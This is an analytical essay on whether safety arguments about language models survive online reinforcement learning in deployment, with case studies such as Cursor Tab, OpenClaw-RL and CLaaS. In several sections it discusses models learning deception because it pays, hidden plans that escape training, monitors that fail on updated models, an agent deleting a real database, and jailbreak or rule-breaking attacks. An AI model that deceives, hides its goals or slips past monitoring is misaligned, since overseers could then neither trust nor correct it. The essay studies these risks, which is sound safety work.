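# Whether safety arguments about language models still hold when the models learn by reinforcement in deployment

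## How a language model can go on learning while people use it

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and software agents on such models, and researchers have developed many safety arguments about whether the models will help criminals, deceive users or act against the wishes of the people who run them. Most of these arguments concern a model that its developer trained, tested and then left unchanged. But the developers of a few systems keep training the models on what happens when people use them, so within days a model may differ from the one that testers examined. Whether the existing arguments cover such systems depends first on how the systems learn.

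### The usual order: train, freeze, test, deploy

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, and a checkpoint is one saved version of them.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs a huge body of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts each next token (a word or part of one). The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training is all the training that follows, including training on people's preferences between answers and on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

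Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model is called a policy. The policy π(a | s, θ) gives the probability of action a in state s when the model has weights θ. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. A reward R(s, a) is a number that scores the action, and training changes θ to raise the average reward. A person or a program only has to score the model's answers, and doesn't have to supply a correct one.

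A model that trains on reward alone can move a long way from ordinary, sensible text. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference checkpoint. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who devised the measure.) Training then maximises

E[R(s, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E means the average, π₀ is the reference checkpoint, β sets the price of moving away, and KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's own outputs. Suppose the reference checkpoint gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each and the new model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. With β at 0.01, the model loses less than 0.004 of reward for that shift, so a modest gain in reward easily pays for it. Much also depends on the reference. If a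 developer keeps replacing it with the latest checkpoint, the penalty restrains each step and puts no limit on the total distance.

When training ends, the developer freezes the model's weights, tests that checkpoint and deploys it. The tests include ability benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. The weights of this frozen model stay the same while people use it. Improvements come only in the next version, which goes through the same steps.

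### Context, store and weights

A system can learn from its users even when the model inside it is frozen. Continual learning is lasting change in behaviour from experience after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three levels by where the system keeps what it has learned.

- **In context.** Information builds up in the context window, the text that the model reads before each reply. A user who corrects a chatbot's mistake will usually see the correction respected for the rest of the session. The next session starts afresh.
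- **In a store.** The system writes notes to an external file or database and reads them in later sessions. Chatbot memory works this way, and so do the skill files of coding agents. Retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the context window, belongs here too.
- **In the weights.** The network's own parameters change in response to experience, and the change persists across sessions.

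Learning is easier to check when it is stored in a memory file than when it changes the model's weights. A supervisor can open the file, read it and delete a line, but a change in the weights is spread over many numbers, none of which has a plain meaning by itself.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also define the distinction formally. They write z for the system's internal state, which includes its conversation history, notes and weights, and p(· | z, x) for the probabilities of its possible outputs given an input x. In a frozen system, z always stays at its starting value, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user, at any date. In a system that learns, the answer also depends on what has happened to the system before. Their definition of a frozen system is stricter than that of a frozen model, because it excludes a chatbot that has a memory file even if its weights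 never change.

They leave out new versions released by a developer and one-off fine-tuning, which is further training on a dataset that a user chooses. Both require someone to decide on a change, whereas continual learning in their sense goes on by itself. This separates learning in the weights from periodic retraining, where a company gathers data for weeks or months and then trains a new version to replace the old one. The boundary is blurred in practice, because a company can retrain so often that the process is close to continuous. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that its developer updates every hour with new information from the internet.

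Online reinforcement learning in deployment is narrower than learning in the weights. It means repeatedly updating a system's weights while it is in service, using rewards computed on its own interactions with real users or environments. The hourly chatbot would not count, because it learns from news and gets no reward. A model that is rewarded for practising programming problems in a laboratory before release would not count either, because it has no users yet.

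### A worked case: Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor, and its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. Each time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. Pressing the Tab key accepts the suggestion, so each suggestion shown gives Cursor feedback at no extra cost, whether or not the programmer accepts it. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to the company post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025).

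Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer bad suggestions, which distract people. One way to do this is to put a filter in front of the language model without changing the model. Jain cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found such a filter in GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant. A small statistical model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Cursor instead changed Tab's weights so that it would stop producing the bad suggestions.

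Jain explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero exactly when p is above 0.25, so a policy that maximises reward will make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is better than one in four and otherwise make none. Nobody has to program that threshold into the model or train it to report p. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would move the threshold to 0.4. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

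To turn verdicts into new weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. Write J(θ) for the average reward of a model with weights θ. The policy gradient theorem states that

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

with the states s drawn from users' actual editing and the actions a drawn from the model itself. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights so that a quantity rises fastest. For each action on record, the trainer finds the direction that would make the action more probable, multiplies it by the reward, and averages over all the actions. Accepted suggestions pull the weights towards more of the same and rejected ones push them away. The trainer takes a small step in the resulting direction and starts again.

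Suppose Tab has only one candidate suggestion in some situation and shows it with probability q, which a single weight controls through a logistic function. The formula then gives a gradient of q(1 − q)(p − 0.25) for that weight. When q is 0.5 and p is 0.4, the gradient is +0.0375, so the model becomes more likely to show the suggestion. If p is 0.1 instead, the gradient is −0.0375 and the model becomes less likely to show it. As q approaches zero, so does the gradient, regardless of what users would now think of the suggestion, because the model gets no feedback on suggestions it doesn't show. This is why policy gradient methods need some randomness in behaviour.

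Cursor also has to keep redeploying because the formula averages over actions from the model with its present weights. After a single update, all the suggestions in the log come from an older version of the model. To get new data, Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users and record how they respond to its suggestions. Deployment, usually the last stage, is therefore part of training here. Jain says that each round, from releasing a checkpoint to having enough fresh data for another update, lasts between an hour and a half and two hours. If the loop ran around the clock, Cursor would make 12 to 16 updates a day, each based on roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

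The formula also assumes that the distribution of states is fixed. In an editor, the model's suggestions have some influence on the code it sees next, because an accepted suggestion becomes part of the file. Pacchiardi and colleagues single out this kind of feedback, from a system's outputs to its later inputs, as a reason why it is hard to predict how a learning system will develop.

According to Jain, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. These are the company's own figures, and the post gives neither the accept rates themselves nor the details of the comparison. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing about a fifth fewer. This would be more consistent with a model that had learned when not to make a suggestion than with one that had learned to write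 better code.

Jain does not describe a release gate (a set of tests that an updated checkpoint must pass before it serves users), though Cursor may have had one. In March 2026 the company reported using a similar method on Composer, its coding agent.

### Other systems on four scales

Systems that learn while people use them differ in how often their weights change, who or what supplies the reward, how many users share an update, and whether an update must pass a release gate before it reaches the public. Three published projects differ from Tab in these respects. All three are experiments, and none of their reported results comes from real users.

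The system closest to Tab is an open reproduction of it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) connects the team's reinforcement learning framework to Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The modified assistant reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when ten seconds pass or the user edits something else. The team did not have enough users to train on, so another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored each completion from 0 to 10. Training raised the score of a coding model with 1.5 billion weights from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 scored by a model of the same family with 32 billion. The team used DeepSeek's scores both to train the model and to measure its improvement, so part of the gain may come from learning what DeepSeek scores highly rather than from writing better completions.

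RLinf used no KL penalty. The team warned that without one, a high learning rate (the size of each training step) could make the model forget what it knew before, so they kept the steps small. Before release, they plan to run an A/B test, which gives the old model to some users and the new one to others, and to deploy the new model only if the acceptance rate improves. Because the training also maximises acceptance, a checkpoint that had become more popular but less safe would pass this test.

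Most conversation offers no signal as clear as accepting or rejecting. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead takes its rewards from what follows each reply. It trains the model behind OpenClaw, a personal agent that works on the user's computer. A judge model reads the user's next message, or the output of the program that the agent ran, and votes +1, −1 or 0 several times; the majority becomes the reward. A repeated request counts as a sign of dissatisfaction. If the message contains a correction, such as a complaint that the agent should have looked at the file first, the judge also condenses it into a hint. The system then gives the model the same prompt with the hint attached, measures how the probabilities of its words change, and trains the model to reproduce those changes without the hint.

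Serving, judging and training run at the same time, so users don't have to wait for an update. In the experiments with personal agents, a training step followed every 16 samples. A larger language model simulated three users: a student who wanted homework that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions the model needed before its first reply suited the user in three sessions in a row. In this test, updating the weights worked better than Mem0, a memory tool that leaves the weights unchanged, only when the three users shared one model. The average was then 10.3 sessions, against 14.5 for Mem0. When each user had a separate model, the averages were nearly the same, at 15.0 sessions with weight updates and 15.1 with Mem0.

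*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents continual learning as a service. A developer points an agent at the server with one line of code, and the model behind the server improves as the agent works. A verifier, which checks whether a reply met the requirements, supplies the reward. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, and the server loads each new adapter while running. Because data is scarce, the system keeps old episodes and trains on them repeatedly, correcting for how much the model has changed since it produced them. With one of the algorithms, keeping episodes in use for up to 25 updates improved results, but keeping them longer made training unstable despite the correction.

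The test by Fallah and colleagues matters for safety because it rewarded a model for obeying rules. The model, which had 8 billion weights, had to follow several complicated rules while a second model tried to talk it into breaking them and adapted as the defence improved. The defender held out 27.2% of the time without any learning, and 75.2% after learning from 100 scenarios with the best of three algorithms. Putting earlier examples into the context window gave 24.1%, slightly worse than no learning. Learning in deployment can therefore make a model more obedient to its rules, not only less, if the reward measures obedience. Fallah and colleagues call the system a prototype, and one task on one small model is weak evidence for anything broader.

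| System | How often the weights change | Source of the reward | Who shares an update | Release gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Users accepting or rejecting suggestions | All users of the default model | Jain describes none |
| RLinf's reproduction | During a training run | A language model standing in for users | Everyone, after deployment | A/B test of the acceptance rate |
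| OpenClaw-RL | After every 16 samples | A judge model reading the next message | One user or several | None among the system's main components |
| CLaaS | Continuously, once enough episodes are in store | A verifier | Whoever uses the one adapter | None in the published algorithm |

When updates are frequent, testers have little time to examine each checkpoint. If all users share the same updates, testers have only one current checkpoint to examine, but one group's habits change the model for everyone else. Updating a separate model for each user confines any damage to that user but creates many more models to test.

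### How common learning in deployment is

Most AI systems still do not change after release, according to *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, says this is true even of systems trained by reinforcement learning. Developers train them at length, then leave them unchanged until performance declines. Yet deployed systems often already receive feedback they could learn from. Recommendation services track what people click on, ride-sharing platforms track which rides end as planned, and coding assistants track which suggestions programmers keep. *Position* uses the term "measurable deployment" for settings like these, where a reward signal remains available after release.

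At the large laboratories, the learning that customers can see takes place in stored notes and the model's context. *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (Hornstein, November 2026) reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam) describes similar features in that autumn's always-on agents. OpenAI's Dots keep context across projects and continue working after the user has left, and Meta's Muse retains information from earlier interactions. Neither feature requires any change in the weights. A brief search of news coverage up to December 2026 found no official announcement that a large laboratory was continuously updating a flagship model's weights from live use. This is weak evidence that none was doing so, since a company could do it without announcing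 it.

Memory features have not settled how such systems should learn. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on sequences of realistic tasks in which earlier experience should help with later ones. Agents often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned. Plain in-context learning did better than systems built to manage memory.

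The start-up Trajectory, whose founders include former researchers from Google DeepMind and Apple, retrains open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, on feedback from a client's own product. One client, Decagon, makes customer-service assistants, and the cases its assistant has to hand over to a human are used in the next round of training. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) describes this retraining as periodic, so it is closer to releasing frequent new versions than to Tab's two-hour loop. The article also notes that success is harder to measure outside programming.

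Trajectory raised $15 million in its first funding round, Infobae reported. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* reports a later round of $45 million and names the legal-software company Harvey and the finance company Rogo among Trajectory's users. Michael Elabd, one of the founders, argued that human involvement in the training makes this approach safer than letting AI systems improve themselves without people. How much safer depends on what the people do. Trajectory wants lawyers and doctors to define good work in their fields, whereas a programmer using Tab contributes only a keystroke.

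## The premises behind safety arguments about language models

A safety argument uses evidence about a system to support the claim that its risk is acceptable. For example, a developer might use test results to argue that a chatbot will not help anyone build a biological weapon. The results support that claim only if certain premises are true, such as the premise that testers asked the kinds of questions that real users will ask. Developers leave many premises unstated because they are plainly true of a frozen model, but some of these become false when the model learns during deployment.

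### How developers set out a safety case

A safety case is a safety argument that a developer has written out in full for one system. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, did so later (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now mention them in their safety policies.

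*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective defines what counts as safe enough. In the paper's example, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds, including which later changes it covers and which require an updated case.

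In the same example, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for further training with up to 10% of pretraining's computation. Beyond those limits, it must prepare a new case. This is one way to cover a model that keeps learning, but the limits concern what the model is able to do. Further training could make a model much less willing to refuse dangerous requests while using very little computation.

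Aircraft manufacturers freeze their software after certification, so the evidence for its safety still applies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with AI systems, which developers keep changing through fine-tuning, new data and new tools. These changes invalidate earlier evidence. A company that builds its product on another company's model may not even know when the model has changed.

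Feakins and her or his co-authors object that most safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the moment of release.

 

Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that a test without a crash is only one part of the case. A developer that only fails to find problems before release has much less evidence that its model is safe. The criticism is only partly fair, because Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document, which the developer should update when, for example, someone finds a new way around the safeguards.

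### Unable, prevented or unwilling

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments into four types and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security service vouches for its safety (deference). Deference means relying on the judgement of other AI systems, which must themselves be trustworthy.

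An inability argument starts with a red team looking for ways the system could cause a catastrophe. The team designs safer proxy tasks, such as answering questions related to bioweapons, that a system must be able to do before it could cause one. Developers then fine-tune the model on these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompting does not reveal. If the model still fails, they conclude that it cannot cause the catastrophe.

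One premise in Clymer and colleagues' argument is that AI systems must remain unable to do the proxy tasks "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window". They give the example of a model that trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers steps towards a weapon that it did not know before. Developers could address this by monitoring the model's abilities after release, or by showing that it is too far from being dangerous for the expected learning to make it so.

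In a control argument, the developer grants that the model might be able to do harm if unrestricted, but claims that safeguards would prevent it. For instance, a second model may monitor its outputs, or the developer may cut off its internet access. A red team then tries to defeat these safeguards. Learning in deployment can weaken the argument even if the safeguards don't change, because the monitor may work less well on the updated model's behaviour than on the original's.

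Trustworthiness arguments concern what a capable model is disposed to do. Developers test whether it follows their rules in many situations and then argue that it will go on following them after release. Clymer and colleagues list ways such an argument could fail, including "drifters", systems whose preferences change too slowly for a short test to detect.

Inability and control arguments both depend on the system's abilities staying below some threshold. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) concludes that both will fail once systems are advanced enough, which leaves developers to rely on trustworthiness. In 2024, however, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting trustworthiness arguments. Learning in deployment makes this harder, because a developer must show that the model is well disposed now and that further rewards will not change this.

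### Six premises about frozen models

Almost every published test result depends on the premise that the tested model is the model in use. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a government institute receives a model, tests it and reports on it before the developer releases that same model. If the model then learns from its users, they are soon using a different model from the one tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) makes the same point about benchmark reports, red-team reviews and outside approvals, which all refer to one particular set of weights. The paper therefore counts the loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of continual learning in deployment. Current evaluations are too expensive to repeat after every update, according to Chan in *What happens after we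 solve continual learning?*.

Several other premises appear in a 2023 dispute. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in their essay "AI is easy to control" that the risk of human extinction from AI is only about 1%. Byrnes (2023) questioned their reasoning in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Byrnes notes that a pretrained language model imitates human text without any reward for doing so, whereas people imitate one another because they want to. Clymer and colleagues list close imitation of a trustworthy human among the properties that could make a system safe. If a model's good behaviour comes mainly from imitating human text, what we know about people helps us predict that behaviour. Those predictions remain useful after post-training only if reinforcement makes just small changes to the behaviour.

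Byrnes doubts that models will change only slightly after release. He expects customers to want a capable generalist that learns each job, the way a start-up founder learns dozens of skills, because no supplier could prepare a specialist for every combination of tasks. He therefore compares this learning to years of a person's life, in which values can change, rather than to a morning spent reading the newspaper.

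Pope and Belrose also likened developers to an innate reward system for the AI, because developers directly change its network. This comparison supports the conclusion that training strengthens the behaviour developers intend, if developers choose the training tasks and rewards. In a live system, they share that choice with users. Cursor decided how many points an accepted suggestion earns, but programmers decide what to work on and when to press Tab to accept a suggestion.

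Reinforcement learning also requires a model to try actions that may turn out badly. In a sandbox, a closed environment with few and well-monitored connections to the outside, a coding agent that deletes a database deletes only a copy, so developers can conclude that learning itself harms nobody. An agent that learns while working for customers might delete a real database before a penalty teaches it not to.

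Pope and Belrose pointed out that researchers can reset an AI's memory after each experiment, which makes the experiments perfectly reproducible. This lets researchers find out what causes a behaviour and check that a correction works. Part of this advantage remains when a model keeps learning in deployment. A developer who saves every checkpoint can still repeat an experiment on last week's model, but needs a further reason to think the result applies to today's model.

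| Premise | Conclusion that rests on it | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tested model is the model in use | Test results describe what users receive | A limit on how far updates can change the tested behaviour, or a test of every update |
| 2. Good behaviour comes mainly from imitating human text | Knowledge of people helps to predict the model | Direct evidence about the behaviour that rewards produce |
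| 3. Reinforcement only adjusts that behaviour slightly | Findings about the pretrained model still apply | A limit on total change from a fixed checkpoint |
| 4. Developers choose the training tasks and rewards | Training strengthens what developers intend | Checks on live data and rewards before each update |
| 5. Mistakes made while learning happen in a sandbox | Learning harms nobody outside | Safeguards that stop harmful actions before they take effect |
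| 6. Experiments can be repeated on an unchanged model | Researchers can find causes and confirm corrections | Experiments that include the learning process |

### The test of transfer

A safety argument about a frozen model also holds for a learning one only if each of its premises stays true or can be replaced by another true premise. The replacement, together with the remaining premises, must still imply the conclusion.

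*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, warns that improved task performance alone does not establish that a system is safe after an update. RLinf's planned A/B test has this weakness because it measures task performance, in the form of the acceptance rate.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) offers a more suitable replacement for the premise that the tested model is the model in use. Its method searches for a region of weights, around the starting ones, in which every model has a required safety property. Training may then move the weights anywhere inside that region. A region that contains only the original weights always qualifies but allows no learning, so the method's practical value depends on how large a region it can certify. When the property concerns a whole distribution of inputs, the developer has only a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high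 probability rather than with certainty.

An update rarely undermines all the evidence for a safety claim. New weights may invalidate a test of refusals, for example, but not a check that the server has no internet connection. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper about AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action, uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim can carry over to a changed system. The developer has to work out which certificates and test cases the change affects. The paper also recommends trying an update in a limited role before giving it full authority, which could partly replace the protection of a sandbox.

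### A failed argument can have a true conclusion

If a safety argument does not transfer to models that learn by reinforcement in deployment, its conclusion is unsupported for those models but may still be true. A model may remain harmless through a thousand updates even though nobody has a good argument that it will.

Byrnes made this distinction about repeated experiments. He wrote that most agents trained by reinforcement keep learning, so once such an agent has read the morning newspaper, earlier experiments on it are invalid, "or at least, open to question". Kaj Sotala replied that someone who had studied him closely for a year would still predict his behavior accurately after he had read the newspaper. Byrnes agreed that the conclusion might well be right, but objected that the original argument no longer established it.

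In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose proposed a replacement premise, that researchers can let the AI learn for a while in different environments and observe what happens. She accepted that learning in deployment is less stable, but expected the instability to damage a system's abilities as well as its good behaviour. She argued that anyone who predicts special danger has to explain why good behaviour would suffer more and why tests would not reveal it. Her premise could replace the old one in safety arguments if the trial environments were similar enough to deployment, but that similarity is harder to achieve when thousands of users shape what the model learns.

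Freezing a model does not guarantee safety. *Position* argues that fixed policies are not a viable, safer alternative to continual learners, because conditions change and a policy that cannot adapt may degrade in unsafe ways. This is a good reason to doubt an old safety test of a frozen model, but it does not show that a learning model is safe, since a model can adapt to new conditions and still acquire new faults.

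### What 300 harmless answers establish

Suppose a tester draws 300 prompts at random from the chemistry questions that ordinary users send to a chatbot. The tester gives each prompt to one checkpoint and finds no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At a rate of 1%, the chance is about 0.049. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The 95% means that, whatever the true rate, a bound calculated this way will be too low in at most 5% of tests. Independence matters because 300 rewordings of one question would reveal much less than 300 separate questions.

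The bound covers only that kind of prompt, so it does not apply to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. It is also weak for a large service. At 400 million requests a day, the number that Cursor Tab handles, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 4 million harmful answers daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

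For a frozen model, the bound still holds next month if users send the same kind of prompts, because the tested model is the model in use. If the model keeps learning, its rate next month, p₁, may differ from the rate at the tested checkpoint, p₀. The test supports p₀ ≤ 0.01. To bound p₁, the developer needs another premise, such as p₁ ≤ p₀ + d for some known d. The 300 trials give no information about d, but if it is known to be 0.005, the bound on p₁ is 0.015.

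A limit on KL divergence could supply the missing premise. Let K be the average divergence of the new model's answers from the tested checkpoint's answers to the same kind of prompts. Sorting the answers into harmful and harmless cannot increase the divergence, so

p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ K

With p₀ at 1% and K at 0.02, p₁ could be as high as 3.6%. With K at 0.37, as in the earlier example of two possible words, it could reach 18%. Keeping p₁ to at most 1.1% would require K to be no more than about 0.00005. These are worst cases, in which the whole change makes harmful answers more likely, and the real rate might fall. The developer would also have to measure K from the tested checkpoint and enforce it as a limit, which a KL penalty does not do.

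The alternative is to test each new checkpoint with 300 fresh prompts. At 12 updates a day, this requires grading 3,600 answers daily. Over 30 days there would be 360 checkpoints, and if every one had a harmful rate of exactly 1%, about 18 would still produce no harmful answers in their tests. Developers would also have to wait for each checkpoint's result before releasing it, because otherwise people would be using a model whose harmful rate had not yet been bounded.

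## Whether good behaviour comes from imitating people or from reward

What we know about people is a fair guide to a chatbot only if its good behaviour comes mainly from imitating people and reinforcement changes it only slightly. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, expects both assumptions to fail as systems become more capable. Some of his critics think the assumptions will hold for longer than he expects, and others think a good safety argument does not need them.

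### The dispute over "AI is easy to control"

Pope and Belrose were optimistic largely because developers can read every weight in a network and calculate which changes will make a desired output more likely. Nobody can do this to a brain. Parents have only role models, rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Pope and Belrose concluded that developers, with far better tools, should succeed more reliably. They also argued that training would remove a secret plan to kill people, because the circuits behind the plan could do more useful work.

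Byrnes replied that children turn out kind mostly because evolution gave people drives to fit in and to care about one another. He added that nobody yet knows how to write those drives as a program. On secret plans, he observed that a person can keep a hidden desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts. He guessed that the brain's reward learning edits desires more crudely than gradient descent, the method developers use to train language models in small calculated steps. Belrose asked why anyone should expect the brain's reward system to erase every secret desire.

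Online reinforcement learning also uses gradient descent, so that guess does not count against it. Its problem is that policy gradient methods adjust a model according to the rewards its outputs receive, so a plan that has not yet affected any output has not been penalized. Training would then remove the plan only if using the plan's circuits for something else raised the reward.

Byrnes asked whether everyone could agree in advance to disavow the essay if developers came to train powerful AI in a meaningfully different way. Pope and Belrose could still argue that such AI was easy to control, but they would have to write a new essay. Byrnes wanted this agreement because some people were already building other kinds of AI and, he thought, were taking the essay as confirmation that their work was nearly free of risk.

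In the comments, Belrose flatly denied that the case depended on AI resembling a language model. She said it required only that developers align the system by directly optimising its weights, rather than by offering it incentives from outside.

Kaj Sotala gave another example of how much of a person stays the same after new experiences. When he first understood how much advanced AI might change the world, he kept walking and brushing his teeth as before, and mostly felt safe around the same kinds of people. He made an exception for children, who change far more than adults. It is unclear whether a model in its first months of deployment is more like an adult or a child.

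Learning in deployment meets Belrose's condition, because companies such as Cursor calculate changes to the weights just as they would before release. But this access only lets a developer move a model towards a target, and the reward sets the target. In the same comments, Byrnes gave the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that became superhuman at Go because it was rewarded for winning. If the developers had reversed the reward, the same network with the same starting weights would have become superhuman at losing. For a deployed model, Belrose's argument therefore needs the further premise that the rewards from users favour the behaviour the developers want.

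### The argument from imitation

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, gave his own reasons for expecting trouble. He mainly has in mind "brain-like AGI", a future artificial general intelligence that would learn its behaviour entirely from rewards and would never go through a stage of imitating text. He also discusses what the same reasoning implies for language models. For them, it has four premises:

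1. Pretraining turns text that a model observes into behaviour.
2. Kindness in human text is usually sincere, so a model that imitates the text mostly acquires kindness that lasts.
3. Training on success strengthens whatever succeeds, including deception where deception pays.
4. A system that keeps learning accumulates changes, so its good intentions on one day do not guarantee good intentions later.

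It follows that people have less reason to trust a system's apparent kindness as text explains less of its behaviour and reward explains more.

The first premise holds because a pretrained model produces whatever it has learned to predict. People do not learn to act this way. Watching someone move an arm helps you predict the movement but does not make your own arm move. People imitate others when they want to, so a teenager may take up skateboarding because someone he admires does it, or avoid it because someone he despises does. Byrnes imagines a person without social instincts who sees a man queuing for ice cream and learns where to find it, but feels no desire to join in or to be polite to the others. He expects a pure reward learner to treat everything people do as information of this kind.

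Belrose could not see why these differences mattered for safety, and she denied that brains cleanly separate expectation from desire. Sotala suggested that people sometimes act out their predictions too, citing accounts of police officers who expect to shoot a suspect and then fire after the suspect has surrendered. Such cases weaken the contrast between brains and language models, but they don't affect the claim that pretraining produces imitation without any reward.

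Byrnes acknowledges exceptions to the second premise. Much of the training text is fiction or raw data, jailbreaks make models behave unlike ordinary people, and an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats. He still regards the apparent niceness of recent language models as real but limited evidence that they are not secretly plotting.

Preference training improves on this evidence less than it may seem to. Suppose that 60% of a pretrained model's behaviour is kind and stays kind, 5% is kind only until betrayal would benefit the model, and 35% is rude or incoherent. Training removes the rude and incoherent answers because human raters can recognise them, but the raters cannot tell the two sorts of kindness apart, so both grow in proportion, to 92% and 8%. The model now seems much nicer, but the odds that its kindness is sincere are still 12 to 1. These percentages are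 only illustrative, and Byrnes makes the same point with a drawing and gives no measurements.

### How much of a skill comes from pretraining

Byrnes attributes about 99% of a current language model's competence to imitation. He supports this with an example, which he calls somewhat made up, of a prompt asking for a difficult mathematical proof. The table shows his guesses for the chance of a correct answer at each stage. The last column gives each increase in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance, so a rise from p to q is log₂(q/p) bits.

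| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| After training on preferences | 1% | 3.3 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. This is a little below 99%, but it still supports the conclusion that post-training contributes little on this measure.

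Even very long online reinforcement could hardly change pretraining's share for this proof. Raising the chance of success from 30% to the maximum of 100% adds only 1.7 bits, so pretraining would still account for 94%. Its share can fall much further only if pretraining leaves the behaviour extremely unlikely.

Suppose a task needs seven unusual steps, and the pretrained model has a one in 1,000 chance of taking each step after completing the previous ones. It would complete the whole task once in 10²¹ attempts. If only complete success earned a reward, a service with 400 million requests a day would almost certainly never produce one, and reinforcement would have nothing to strengthen. But if each step earned a reward, the model could learn the steps one after another from a few thousand attempts each. If it eventually succeeded half the time, and its chance before pretraining was the same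 10⁻⁵⁰, reinforcement would have supplied 69 of 165 bits, or 42%. Long online reinforcement can therefore considerably reduce the share that comes from imitation, provided that rewards arrive along the way and the model builds on what it has already learned.

The result also depends on the starting point. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random network has about one chance in 10²³⁵⁰ of writing a particular proof of 500 tokens. Measured from that network, pretraining's share would be about 99.9%, but most of those bits would represent learning to write mathematics at all, which is little evidence of how the model treats people.

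For safety, the share of bits that comes from imitation matters less than how reinforcement changes the dangerous behaviour. Suppose a pretrained model deceives its user in 0.1% of a certain kind of case, and later reinforcement raises this to 30%. That increase is 8.2 bits, the same as post-training contributes in Byrnes's example. Imitation could still account for 95% of the bits, but someone who judged the model by its pretrained version would expect 1 deception in 1,000 such cases and encounter 300.

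A weak KL penalty would not prevent this. Raising the rate of deception from 0.1% to 30% requires a divergence of at least 1.46 in these cases. With β at 0.01, as in the earlier example, the smallest possible penalty is about 0.015, while the average reward would rise by 0.299 if each deception earned one point.

### Whether reinforcement creates behaviour or selects it

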